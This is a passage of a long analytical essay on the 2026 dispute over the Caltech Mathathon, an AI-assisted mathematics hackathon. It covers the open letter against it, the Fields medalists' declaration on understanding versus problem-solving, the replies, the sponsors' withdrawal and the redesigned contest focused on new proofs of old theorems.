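The mathematics is equally inconclusive. Howlett reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, while the company insisted that the proofs differ significantly. After a first look, Alpöge thought OpenAI's proof was closer to another Euler proof the pair had than to the one they had published. That would be worrying if the other proof existed only in their drafts. But all of these arguments go back to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa,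 whose papers were public, so OpenAI's agents could have found the ideas in their stored copy of the internet.

So the charge remains unproven, and on the public evidence OpenAI's model more likely learned the approach from the literature. If it had learned a decisive step from the drafts, that would be much worse than an ordinary scoop. Under the European Mathematical Society's rule on ideas learned in conversation, it would be plagiarism if a person did it, and it shouldn't matter that the model got the idea from its training data.

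Only OpenAI can settle the matter, by disclosing which of the pair's accounts were eligible for training and releasing the agents' logs, as TNW suggests. Until companies do this routinely, mathematicians have to rely on the companies' terms of service. Popular AI found that OpenAI may train on what people enter in personal ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless they opt out, but that it excludes business products and its API by default.

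The Mathathon's teams would have faced the same risk, because they would have spent 40 hours typing their best ideas into the products of companies competing to solve the same kind of problem. The organizers could have avoided most of this risk by requiring accounts whose data the sponsors do not train on.

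## Whether solving problems is the purpose of mathematics

Being scooped hurts because mathematicians give so much credit to whoever solves a problem first. Yet the *Open Letter about the Mathathon* denied that solving problems is the purpose of mathematics. It accused AI companies of "a campaign of scientific misinformation about the goals of mathematical research", meaning that they present mathematics as a race to settle famous conjectures. The signatories consider explaining and teaching theorems part of the work, along with proving them.

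Misinformation normally means false statements, and the signatories quoted no company's statement about the goals of mathematics. A company that announces solved problems and leaves out the rest of the subject gives a lopsided picture, which is a milder fault. Mathematicians had also encouraged that picture, for example with the Millennium Prizes, which reward solutions to famous problems.

The signatories objected to one sentence on the students' website, Caltech Mathathon (2026), calling its claim that AI settles conjectures faster "both motivated and empirically dubious". Whether AI is faster is a factual question that dates can settle, but no AI result can settle whether mathematics aims at understanding, because that depends on what mathematicians value. The signatories listed both complaints under "misinformation", so a reader could easily think that they must both be right or both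 be wrong.

### Whether AI is faster

It was respectable to doubt AI's abilities that summer. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, an August 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, places AI models "nowhere near" experienced academic mathematicians, though it grants that they had produced stunning results. Its examples include an attempt by Anthropic's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

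But the signatories also feared that teams would overtake mathematicians working on the same results, which can happen only if AI is sometimes faster. Two days before the letter came out, OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof its agents had found in about 88 hours.

The October 6 release then included claimed proofs in the field of Tasmin Chu, who drafted the letter. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medalist known for his work on percolation, wrote that OpenAI claimed to have proved every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, quotes him as saying he had expected a few of them, but "not all of them".

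Later that month AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to determine whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition has a form such as "A or B or not C". Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Better methods had reduced the 2 to about 1.31. The hypothesis was that no method could reduce it below some fixed number greater than 1, and computer scientists had derived many other results from the hypothesis.

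An OpenAI model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT cannot be solved in subexponential time. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that the result came with a formal proof in Lean. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input.

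On November 20, Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had worked with Tristan Buckmaster on fluids, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that by the next day independent mathematicians had verified every step with several proof-checking programs.

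The letter's factual claim was already doubtful when the signatories published it, and by the end of November it was plainly wrong. Alpöge took part in the Riemann proof, so AI did not produce it alone, but a Mathathon team would also have been people working with a model.

AI does not solve every conjecture faster than mathematicians do. OpenAI's October model produced claimed full solutions to only about 6% of the problems it tried. Its speed also comes partly from running many agents at once, since 10,000 agents running for 88 hours would add up to about 100 years of machine time. These facts are little comfort to someone who has spent two years on a problem that a company's agents then settle in four days.

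The signatories were probably right that the claim was "motivated", because the companies sell the models and the organizers wanted people to apply, but the claim could still be true.

These points don't affect the claim about purpose. The distinction between solving and understanding is urgent because AI is fast. If AI had been slow, mathematicians could have kept using solved problems as a rough measure of understanding, since somebody would have had to understand each solution to find it.

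### The declaration of September 11

The day after the letter, 25 Fields Medalists, including Peter Scholze, who also signed the letter, published a declaration based on this distinction. They began by granting that AI models can now solve major open problems in many fields, which is in some tension with the letter's doubts about AI.

Tao (2026) explains in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that the text grew out of a week of discussions among the medalists, who thought the matter too urgent to consult more widely. All four winners from 2010 and all four from 2022 signed.

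| Year of medal | Authors of the declaration |
|---|---|
| 1978 | Pierre Deligne |
| 1986 | Simon Donaldson |
| 1990 | Shigefumi Mori |
| 1994 | Pierre-Louis Lions, Efim Zelmanov |
| 1998 | Maxim Kontsevich, Curt McMullen |
| 2006 | Andrei Okounkov, Terence Tao, Wendelin Werner |
| 2010 | Elon Lindenstrauss, Ngô Bảo Châu, Stanislav Smirnov, Cédric Villani |
| 2014 | Artur Avila, Manjul Bhargava, Martin Hairer |
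| 2018 | Caucher Birkar, Alessio Figalli, Peter Scholze |
| 2022 | Hugo Duminil-Copin, June Huh, James Maynard, Maryna Viazovska |
| 2026 | Yu Deng |

Their main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The primary goal of mathematics is conceptual understanding.
2. Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and taught.
3. AI companies announce solutions in a rush and at a growing pace, without that slower work.
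4. Therefore, the companies' push to solve problems as a benchmark no longer serves the goal and may damage it.

Calegari, a number theorist at Chicago, gives an example of how a proof can matter more than its conclusion. The sum of the reciprocals of the cubes, 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + 1/64 + …, is about 1.202. In 1978 Roger Apéry proved that it cannot be written as a fraction of whole numbers. Hardly anyone needs to know that, but the proof has inspired Calegari for over 30 years because it suggests an unexplained connection between two parts of mathematics.

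A poor measure of progress might only be useless, but the medalists expected damage because ideas and students take time to develop. Advisers give students problems mainly to build their skills, and an idea from an AI model would never become "fully alive" unless mathematicians chose to develop it. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) reports that Tao had described the textbook as the last stage of that development in a lecture that summer. It adds that engineers and physicists learn from textbooks rather than the latest papers, and that AI models owe much of their success to textbooks.

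The medalists added that rushed announcements leave no time to write up a result properly, isolate its new methods or cite earlier work, and that this raises "severe attribution and plagiarism questions". They named no company and did not use the word "misconduct". These complaints were well founded, given the citations OpenAI missed in August. The October papers later confirmed the complaint about write-ups. Calegari called them "atrociously written", though he found "tremendous ideas" in them.

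They did not oppose AI as such. They thought it could speed up genuine study and that the outcome would depend largely on who controls it. They asked mathematicians, companies and society to act urgently, but did not say what anyone should do.

Tao's signature was particularly significant because he had long been optimistic about AI. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reports that he appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months before the declaration, and that two days before it he wrote that the situation had deteriorated markedly. The medalists invited others to sign, and the website listed more than 7,200 signatories by September 16.

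### What the replies deny

Tim Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, did not sign the letter. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) denies that understanding is the primary goal for every mathematician. Some want above all to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end, while others want above all to understand and value solving problems as a means to that. Gowers thinks it has been good for mathematics to have people all along this range, and he did not want to tell a large share of them, himself included, that their temperament was wrong.

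He agreed that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove a special case of Fermat's Last Theorem, that the difference between two successive cubes is never a cube. The cubes 0, 1, 8, 27 and 64 have the differences 1, 7, 19 and 37. The differences of those are 6, 12 and 18, and the next row is 6 and 6. He found that taking differences of nth powers in this way always leads to a constant row of n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. This didn't help him with Fermat's Last Theorem, but when he later studied polynomials he understood them much better.

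Gowers's objection is fair, but it weakens the medalists' argument only slightly. The argument still holds if understanding is just one of the main goals of mathematics, provided that the companies neglect it. People who love solving problems also have their own grievance, because AI takes away the part they enjoy most. Gowers agreed that mathematics faces a crisis. He disclosed that OpenAI had given him early and free access to models but had never paid him.

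In his reply in Proofs and Prompts, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but he denies that AI-generated proofs fall outside it. He argues that standards of understanding have changed before, as geometric constructions gave way to symbolic calculation and later to computer-assisted proofs, and that mathematicians already build on theorems they don't fully understand. On this view, formally verified machine proofs are another tool for mathematicians. A whole community may have to work out what such a proof means, as has happened with some human proofs.

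Nguyen's second argument is that understanding does not have to come first. He calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and argues that a useful truth is worth having whether or not anyone can explain it. He compares AI with satellite navigation, which lets people find their longitude, once a hard problem, without any expertise.

The comparison works for people who only want an answer. A sailor wants to know where the ship is and doesn't care how the receiver works it out. An engineer may want a theorem in the same way, but a mathematician usually wants to know why it is true. The comparison therefore depends on the view of mathematics that the medalists reject.

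The second reply on the site came from M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc at LMU Munich, who agreed that mathematics is about understanding but was "completely dissatisfied" with the declaration. Doğan found it obvious that corporations have different goals from mathematicians. Doğan argued that the medalists assumed the companies were at fault for treating solved problems as the measure of success, when universities had long hired people by their publication lists. Doğan thought it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Doğan also questioned the assumption that AI will get extremely good at proving theorems yet stay limited in other ways.

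The point about incentives has plenty of support. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes a profession that gives its best jobs to those who prove the hardest theorems and counts exposition against people. He quotes G. H. Hardy, who dismissed exposition as "work for second-rate minds". Gowers spent roughly half his working time for about five years editing the *Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a large book of explanations, and has said that winning a Fields Medal made him feel freer to take on such work. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) thinks it a shame that anyone should need a medal to feel free to do so.

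Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, proposed that universities give credit for what he calls motivated explanations, which answer the question "how would you think of that?" Unlike a proof, which starts with definitions and must be correct in every statement, a motivated explanation introduces a definition only once the reader can see the problem it solves, and it may begin with a natural idea that turns out to be wrong. Sanderson concedes that no program like Lean will ever check such explanations. Hiring committees would have to rely on judgment, which is harder to defend than a count of theorems.

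Doğan's objection shows that the medalists' remedy was incomplete, but not that their argument was wrong. It can be true both that mathematicians have rewarded the wrong thing for decades and that AI companies are making the consequences worse.

### A proof without an explanation

The medalists wrote before the two biggest results of the autumn, which bear on their argument in opposite ways.

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines of Lean code, probably more than people had ever written in that language. There is no readable version. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at one passed 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

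Even so, the bare answer is very useful. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and a standard formula overestimates this number by about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that the error there is less than about 1.1 million, and it gives a similar bound for every larger number. Number theorists had proved many theorems by assuming the hypothesis, and all of those now hold outright. Nguyen is right here that a truth can be useful before anyone understands it.

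But most number theorists already believed the hypothesis. They wanted to know why it was true, and they still don't know. If a person had found the proof without AI, at least one person would have understood it. This is very close to what the medalists feared, that solving a problem would no longer bring new insight.

After the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, by contrast, researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Fortnow. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (2026), the computer scientist Amit Sahai also argues that AI contributes much more than answers. He credits the systems he had worked with for "beautiful new ideas" and expects that mathematicians won't be able to keep up with them. So the premise that AI solutions come without insight is too broad. Some contain good ideas that people can extract quickly, though others are so long that nobody has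 managed to extract any.

It is also uncertain whether solving a field's famous problems will drive people out of it. Calegari cites as a precedent the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. Daniel Gorenstein announced that it was complete in 1983, although one case took another two decades. Interest in the subject cooled once the famous problem was solved, even though rich questions remained. People completed the classification without AI, so the danger is not new, but AI could bring it to many fields at once.

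Calegari does not think the loss is inevitable. He thinks famous problems only mark the limits of what people understand, and that solving every problem in his area would no more finish number theory than the periodic table finished chemistry. He wants mathematicians to hire people who return to solved problems and look for what the first proof missed. *Egoless Mathematics in the AI Era* (Karthik, Sahai and Xue, 2026) similarly argues that if mathematicians can't separate the worth of their work from producing results and showing individual ability, AI may have exposed a weakness in how they think about that work.

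### Whether forty hours is enough

The letter's signatories applied their view of the purpose of mathematics to the Mathathon, writing that forty hours "is not enough time to deeply understand, solve, and communicate a problem".

That is true of almost any serious problem if people have to do all three by themselves. At the Mathathon, a model would have done much of the solving, and a successful attempt might have taken only a few hours, as in OpenAI's October release. A lucky team could have spent most of the weekend understanding its proof and writing it up.

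How much someone could have understood in 40 hours would have depended on the proof. In that time, a normal working week, a good graduate student can master a 12-page argument in a familiar subject and explain it to others. The 199-page proof about the zeta function from October would take much longer. Someone who read a page a minute for 40 hours would get through 2,400 pages, less than 1% of Alpöge's abandoned draft.

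The organizers had planned for this concern by including a defense before mathematicians and prizes for well-explained results. These features are closer to the medalists' idea of mathematics than to a race, and the signatories did not mention them.

They could have answered that an oral defense only shows whether a team understands its proof. It can't give a team the weeks that deep understanding takes, and a team might have used the same model to rehearse plausible answers. The organizers also sent a mixed message by telling teams to "solve an open problem" in the headline on their Caltech Mathathon page. A team that wanted attention would presumably have picked the most famous problem it could.

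Mathematicians hold week-long workshops on open problems, which allow about as many working hours as the Mathathon's 40. Nobody expects participants to leave with a finished and well-explained theorem, and many go on working together for months. The signatories' standard would rule out these workshops too, so the length of the event was a weak objection by itself. The short time was a stronger argument against awarding prizes for new theorems at the end of the weekend. A contest for the best explanation of an existing AI-generated proof would have suited 40 hours better.

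## Whether the event should have been suspended, and what happened to it

By late September the Mathathon's organizers had agreed to a contest somewhat like that, after a public demand to give up the event altogether. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* also raised objections that had little to do with the nature of mathematics, citing the sponsors' influence, the price of the AI credits and the risks for students.

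### The sponsors' influence

The signatories wrote that the companies' goals "are not necessarily aligned with the aims of scientific research". They feared that sponsorship would give the companies more leverage over mathematics.

They did not explain how the leverage works, but it could take several forms. A student who has spent a weekend with $20,000 of free credits may not want to work without them again, and may later ask a department to pay. When leading mathematicians judge a contest that carries a company's logo, the company gains some of their prestige. Two rival sponsors would also have gained a public comparison between their models. A sponsor gets these benefits even if it has no say in the rules or the prizes.

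If a donor's different aims were enough to compromise an event, much of mathematics would already be compromised, because mathematicians have long taken money from people with other goals. A businessman founded the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium Prizes, and the Simons Foundation's fortune came from a hedge fund. The Caltech Mathathon website listed a program of DARPA, a military research agency, directly below Anthropic, and the signatories did not object to that.

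Hedge funds don't sell proofs or tools for finding them, but the Mathathon sponsors' products would have done much of the mathematics at the event, and the participants were possible future customers. Many medical schools restrict drug companies' gifts to students for a similar reason. So the signatories were right to single out AI companies, but their argument supports placing conditions on the sponsorship more than canceling the event. For instance, the organizers could have required every team to report its failed attempts. A hundred such reports would have been a useful record of how often the models present a false proof as correct, which the companies seldom publish, and writing them would have been the kind of critical engagement the signatories wanted.

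### The price of a proof

In two sentences about cost, the signatories argue that no reasonable future has $20,000 in credits for every research mathematician, and that the event is therefore an example of an unequal way of doing research. They seem to have overlooked that the $20,000 was for a team, which comes to $5,000 each in a team of four.

The bigger difficulty is that each team's $20,000 in credits may be far more than a proof costs. OpenAI's ten August results reportedly cost $2,000, but that could be the total or the cost per problem. One team's credits would have paid for all ten results ten times if it was the total, and once if it was per problem.

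Neither calculation includes problems the model tried and failed to solve, but the October release allows a rough estimate that does. OpenAI claimed a full solution for about one problem in 17, at an estimated $100 to $1,000 per result. If failures cost as much as successes, each full solution cost between about $1,700 and $17,000. Even the higher figure is below a team's budget, although the teams could not have used that unreleased model.

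The signatories' claim that not every mathematician could have such a budget is true if proving a theorem with AI costs $20,000, but false if it costs $200. If 100,000 mathematicians each proved one theorem a year this way, the total at the higher price would be $2 billion, several times what the National Science Foundation spends on mathematics. At the lower price it would be $20 million, which a handful of funders could cover.

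OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was a better example of inequality. The company spent several million dollars on computing for it and used an internal model that nobody outside could have rented at any price. A professor with a modest grant can afford to try AI on ordinary problems, but only a few companies can make an attempt on that scale. By comparison, the Mathathon would have spread access a little more widely, since it offered large budgets to people who did not work for an AI company. Nor does holding a contest commit anyone to funding the whole profession, just as a school that sends six students to a mathematics olympiad does not promise the trip to everyone.

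### The students' interests

The signatories accused the organizers of a "failure to care for young mathematicians". They argued that mathematicians do not yet agree on how to judge AI-generated results or how to deal with AI companies, so taking part in an event tied to Anthropic and OpenAI could later hurt a participant's reputation. They also argued that the companies would take credit for the students' work. They concluded that the event exploited people at the start of their careers.

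The prediction about credit was reasonable. In May, headlines said that an OpenAI model had solved Erdős's problem, and a newspaper reporting on a Mathathon proof would probably have named Claude or ChatGPT before it named three undergraduates. But within mathematics, credit goes mostly to the people named on the paper, and a rule that every team owns and signs its own results would have protected that credit.

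"Exploits" is harder to defend, because the participants stood to gain credits, a chance at prizes, and the attention of leading mathematicians. The companies might still have gained more. A hundred teams working for 40 hours would have produced 4,000 team-hours of skilled prompting on research problems, and a company could learn a lot from that record if its terms allowed it to train on the data. The signatories did not mention this, although it is probably the best evidence for their charge.

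The strongest objection is that students can judge for themselves. They are adults, the sponsors providing the credits were named, and Sinclair argues that people don't need experts' permission to follow a question. That principle protects students' freedom to work on problems with AI, but it doesn't entitle them to a sponsored contest. Sinclair is also as opposed to needing a corporation's endorsement as to needing an expert's.

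A sophomore also can't easily know how a hiring committee ten years from now will view a weekend with OpenAI. The signatories knew more about this, since many of them sit on such committees or soon will, and it was fair of them to warn students. But students who read the letter then had the information they needed to decide. Canceling the event would have protected only those who had heard the warning and still wanted to come, which is much harder to justify than warning them.

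### The organizers' reply

The students do not seem to have expected a fight. According to Quanta Magazine, the event began one day in August, when Caiman Moreno-Earle, a 19-year-old sophomore, wondered aloud what would happen if a few friends locked themselves in a basement with AI for 40 hours and tried to solve some open problems. By August 31 they had a website and a million dollars in promised credits, but they had had very little time to think about referees, authorship or the politics of the profession.

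The organizers replied to the letter on September 10 in *A response from Mathathon*. The Chinese news site ifeng, relaying a report by Business Insider, gives the main passage in translation. The organizers said they had not meant to cause such a stir. They thought that events like theirs encourage young people to stay enthusiastic about mathematics, use modern tools to catch their interest, and help them stay hopeful at a confusing time. They also said that they had never run anything of this size before and were grateful for all the feedback.

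In the passage, the organizers make the small concession that they were inexperienced, and they give a real answer to the charge that they did not care about young mathematicians. Both sides were worried about the same students, but the signatories wanted to protect them from the companies, while the organizers thought the greater danger was that they would become discouraged and leave mathematics. Undergraduates in September 2026 had reason to wonder what would be left for them to prove by the time they had doctorates, and letting them try the new tools is one sensible response to that worry. But the organizers' purpose does not answer the complaint about verification, because a contest that is good for morale can still leave other people with many proofs to check.

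The same account describes a rule that at least partly answers the signatories' objection that 40 hours is too short. The 40 hours were only the first round. Teams whose answers were promising and clearly explained would advance to a second round, with six months and additional credits to develop their work. The signatories do not mention this round when they make their objection. Six months is a respectable length for a research project, but the objection still applied to the teams that did not advance, which may have been most of them, because they would have had only one weekend to check their results.

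### OpenAI and Anthropic leave

OpenAI withdrew as a sponsor early in the dispute, on September 10, the same day the organizers replied. Dan Roberts, a research lead at the company, announced the decision on X. In the post, which McKay reproduces in part, Roberts acknowledged that the rapid progress of AI in mathematics "is disruptive". He said OpenAI had considered some mathematicians' concerns and wanted to talk more with mathematicians about how best to integrate the technology and communicate its effects.

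OpenAI conceded very little in this response. McKay pointed out that the mathematicians had written "destructive" and OpenAI had answered with "disruptive", a word that technology companies generally use as praise. The quoted part of the post does not mention slop, unpaid checking or misconduct. The signatories had not asked OpenAI to withdraw.

OpenAI had other reasons to avoid controversy that week. It had made its Navier–Stokes announcement two days earlier and was still facing questions about Tristan Buckmaster's prompts. A contest in which students typed their research ideas into OpenAI's products was certain to attract more such questions. The withdrawal is consistent with the signatories' view that the company saw the Mathathon as advertising, because a company drops an advertisement once it starts to do harm. It is equally consistent with OpenAI's explanation that it had listened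 to mathematicians. OpenAI's later actions slightly favor its explanation, since in October it set up an advisory group of mathematicians and pledged money to a mathematics foundation, though these steps were also good publicity.

The students immediately lost half their budget, because OpenAI had matched Anthropic's $1 million and was paying for about $10,000 of each team's $20,000. Anthropic's half would still have been enough for a weekend, since it was about five times the cost of the ProofCouncil run. Losing a famous sponsor on the day of a public protest probably did more damage than losing the credits.

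Anthropic said nothing at first. The website still listed it as a top sponsor on September 11, and McKay reported that neither company had answered Business Insider's request for comment. Shortly after OpenAI withdrew, Anthropic and the organizers parted ways by mutual agreement, according to Quanta. That wording leaves unclear who wanted the separation. Anthropic may have been glad to leave an awkward situation, or the students may have concluded that they could not reconcile with their critics while an AI company was paying.

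The smaller sponsors, most of them start-ups, attracted hardly any attention, and the letter named only Anthropic and OpenAI. Caltech's administration also kept a low profile, and none of these three press accounts quotes it. The university was open to AI in mathematics. On October 7 Caltech (2026) announced an AI platform it was building with the American Institute of Mathematics (AIM) to organize and support mathematical work without losing sight of what it called the more human aspects of the process. One of Caltech's professors made the university's most useful contribution to the dispute.

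### How the two sides came to an agreement

That professor was Sergei Gukov. He and Terence Tao brought together some of the organizers, mostly undergraduates, and some of the signatories, largely graduate students. The talks were just beginning when OpenAI pulled out, so its withdrawal did not prompt them. But it may have made agreement easier, at least for those who shared Tasmin Chu's view that mathematicians should refuse all gifts from AI companies.

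Tao told Quanta that there was "less disagreement between them than might initially have been reported". This understated the dispute, in which one side had asked the other to "give up this harmful enterprise entirely", but it was accurate about what the students wanted. Brian Zhao, one of the organizers, said they had realized that "you didn't have to solve an open problem to push mathematics forward". After that, they could accept Mayla Ward's suggestion of looking for new proofs of old results while keeping the weekend, the teams and the AI.

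The two sides published a joint statement on Tao's blog on September 28, 18 days after the letter appeared on Proofs and Prompts. By then, the algorithmic trading firm XTX Markets and the Foundation for Science and AI Research (SAIR) had joined as backers, and between them they provided funding and logistical support. SAIR is a nonprofit that Tao leads, and it already ran open competitions in AI and science. (Quanta gives its name as the Society for Artificial Intelligence Research.) By late November, the notes to the Learning Curve episode called the event the "Caltech x SAIR Mathathon" and linked to its page on SAIR's competition site.

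The plan had by this time changed twice:

| | August | By September 10 | After the joint statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | October 9 | October 30 | Mid-November |
| Task | Solve open conjectures or build new theories | Solve an unsolved problem | Work on problems from a public list, with the focus on new proofs of old results |
| Main backers | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI | SAIR and XTX Markets |
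| First stage | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Second stage | More prizes once mathematicians had verified the results | Six months and more credits for selected teams | Two months of revising and writing up with mentors for some teams |

The signatories got roughly the suspension they asked for, since the event did not go ahead as advertised, but the organizers did not abandon the enterprise, which was the second request. This was probably the better result. The complaints about checking, competing with people's research projects and relying on the sponsors all concerned features that the organizers could change, and they agreed on the changes in less than three weeks. To make a good argument for canceling, the signatories would have had to show that no version of the contest was acceptable, and some of them evidently did not believe that.

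The letter is very likely why the organizers restructured the event. Some signatories had already proposed ways to restructure it and found the responses unacceptable, but within weeks of the letter the organizers accepted a thorough restructuring. Two eminent mediators helped, and they might have succeeded without a public protest, but they would have had less reason to step in and the students would have had less reason to listen. The letter was hard on the undergraduates, however, because hundreds of mathematicians, including a Fields medalist, publicly called their project harmful when much of the anger was about OpenAI.

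A few graduate students talked to the organizers, but they could not speak for everyone who had signed the letter. Signatories who thought any hackathon on research mathematics was a mistake had no reason to change their minds after the agreement.

### New proofs of old theorems

Zhao began to collect published proofs that are long and hard to understand. One is Walter Feit and John Thompson's proof of the odd order theorem, which fills the whole Fall 1963 issue of the *Pacific Journal of Mathematics*, more than 250 pages. It is a good illustration of what the new format requires of a team.

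The theorem concerns finite groups and the simple groups that make them up. The most basic simple groups are the rotations of a regular polygon with a prime number of sides, but others are far more complicated. Feit and Thompson proved that if a group has an odd number of elements, all of its building blocks are of the basic kind. Every complicated simple group therefore has an even number of elements. This result was one of the first big steps toward the classification of finite simple groups.

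Nobody seriously doubts the theorem. Other mathematicians reworked the argument over several decades and published the revision as two books, and in 2012 a team led by Georges Gonthier finished a formal proof in Coq, a language similar to Lean. But the proof is still very long, and a reader can follow every step without seeing why a one-line statement needs hundreds of pages. A short proof, or one with a clear central idea, would be a real contribution even though it wouldn't resolve an open question.

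That makes it a good test of the declaration's claim that understanding is what matters in mathematics. It may also be too hard, since specialists in finite groups have been looking for a short proof for 60 years and a team would be unlikely to find one in a weekend. More modest goals seem feasible, such as replacing one chapter of the argument with a simpler one, and Zhao's list presumably includes easier cases.

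It is harder to tell whether a proof is new in this format than in the original one, because the full solution to a truly open problem can't already be in the literature. An AI model has probably been trained on the old proof, the books that revise it and the lecture notes that explain it. If it produces a "new" argument, someone has to work out whether the idea is new or reworded from an obscure source. Judges will therefore have to search the literature carefully, and the mentors will have to know it well. Deciding which of two correct proofs is clearer also takes judgment, since Lean can verify that both are correct but can't rank them.

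### The letter's predictions under the new plan

The contest never took place in the form the signatories made predictions about, so nobody will find out whether they were right. But the new plan shows which of their concerns the organizers took seriously.

They dealt most fully with the worry about other people's research. A new proof of a theorem from 1963 takes nothing away from the theorem's discoverers and threatens only the work of the few people trying to simplify the same argument. It is also unlikely to make headlines, so AI companies have little reason to race for it and the public is unlikely to be misled about what mathematicians do.

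The burden of checking becomes smaller, and some of it moves to the event's mentors. If a team's new proof of an old theorem is wrong, the theorem is still true, and nobody has to drop other work to find the error. Mentors will spend two months with some of the teams before those teams finish their write-ups. This is still expert labor, and it is unpaid if the mentors are volunteers. But unlike readers of OpenAI's October manuscripts, the mentors will have chosen the work, will know whose drafts they are reading, and can send a draft back to the team that wrote it.

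The organizers made a partial concession on time. The first stage still lasts 40 hours, and the second has been cut from the six months planned in September to two, but its purpose is now to revise and explain the work rather than to push the research further. For a proof whose main merit is supposed to be clarity, two months with an experienced mentor may well be more useful than six months with extra credits.

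The change of sponsors only partly answers the complaint about corporate influence. XTX Markets is also a company, although it has less to gain from mathematicians' approval because it trades on financial markets and does not sell them AI models. If the new backers pay for the teams to use Claude or ChatGPT, Anthropic and OpenAI will still have the teams as customers, though they will lose the publicity.

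SAIR Foundation's *Open Models for Mathematics* invites mathematicians to help build AI models whose weights, code and training methods anyone can inspect. SAIR promises to train on users' data only with their explicit consent and to report its models' failures as well as their successes. The first models are meant to help with the everyday work of following difficult arguments, checking references, exploring examples, writing code and formalizing proofs. UCLA's *Mathematicians develop their own AI tools amid concerns over commercial models* describes Open Math OS, a platform Tao recently demonstrated, which gives mathematicians open-source models, cloud computing and tools for working together.

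These promises would meet several of the complaints against OpenAI, including Buckmaster's about his prompts. Like the old sponsors, though, the contest's new host wants mathematicians to use more AI, and its leader is one of the two people who settled the dispute. This is not improper, and a nonprofit that answers to mathematicians is easier to trust with such an event than a company selling to them. But the settlement gave little to mathematicians who think the subject needs less AI, whoever provides it.

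The risk to participants' reputations has probably shrunk the most. A student has little to fear from a hiring committee for taking part in an event that Tao's foundation supports and that some of the letter's signatories helped design. Changes to the rules could not have achieved this without other mathematicians' approval.

Zhao said that the organizers wanted "to heal the community through this event instead of dividing it". Quanta reported on October 22 that the event would take place in mid-November. On that schedule, the teams chosen for the second stage would finish their papers in mid-January 2027 at the earliest. Specialists could then judge whether any new proof is easier to understand than the one it replaces.

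## How the letter relates to the other protests of 2026

The agreement over the Mathathon settled a dispute about one event. By then mathematicians had also made three broader protests about AI in their subject, asking for something different in each.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), by Jarod Alper, Michael Barany and 14 colleagues, set standards of conduct for mathematicians and the organizations they deal with. The September declaration by 25 Fields medalists stated a grievance but proposed no particular remedy. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* sought to stop one event. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), founded the same week, asks its members to refuse to work with AI companies.

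The table also includes the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). It grew out of one of the protests and published norms for AI companies, but it is not a protest group itself.

| Document or group | Kind | Addressed to | Main request | Signed by | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leiden Declaration, June 2 | Norms | Mathematicians, their organizations, governments, AI companies | Disclose AI use, credit sources, keep people responsible for results | 16 authors; more than 4,400 signatories | The International Mathematical Union and three other bodies endorsed it |
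| Mathathon letter, September 10 | Stopping one event | Student organizers | Suspend the contest and abandon it | 771 people at publication | The students redesigned the contest |
| Medalists' declaration, September 11 | Grievance | Mathematicians, AI companies, society | Deal with the problem urgently | 25 medalists; later nearly 8,000 supporters | OpenAI approached mathematicians about an advisory board |
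| AHM, announced September 12 | Refusal | Individual mathematicians | Do not work with AI companies | 1,008 members by October 21 | Some mathematicians went on working with OpenAI |
| AGMAI's advice, September 29 | Norms | AI companies | Stop testing advanced problems on private models; release results responsibly | Nine members | OpenAI followed part of it |

These kinds of protest overlap, since the letter also states a grievance against AI companies. But its request was the easiest to grant, because a few students could change their own contest. The medalists made no request specific enough for anyone to clearly grant or refuse.

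The number of AHM members is not comparable to the number of signatures on a declaration either. Signing takes a minute and commits the signatory to very little, while AHM's members publicly accept limits on their own work. About a thousand members may therefore show stronger feeling than several thousand signatures.

### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025 about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists met at the Lorentz Center in Leiden to discuss the mechanization of mathematics. Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology then convened a working group of 16, which spent eight months on the text. Gizmodo quoted one member, Rodrigo Ochigame, as saying that agreeing on it "tested everyone's patience".

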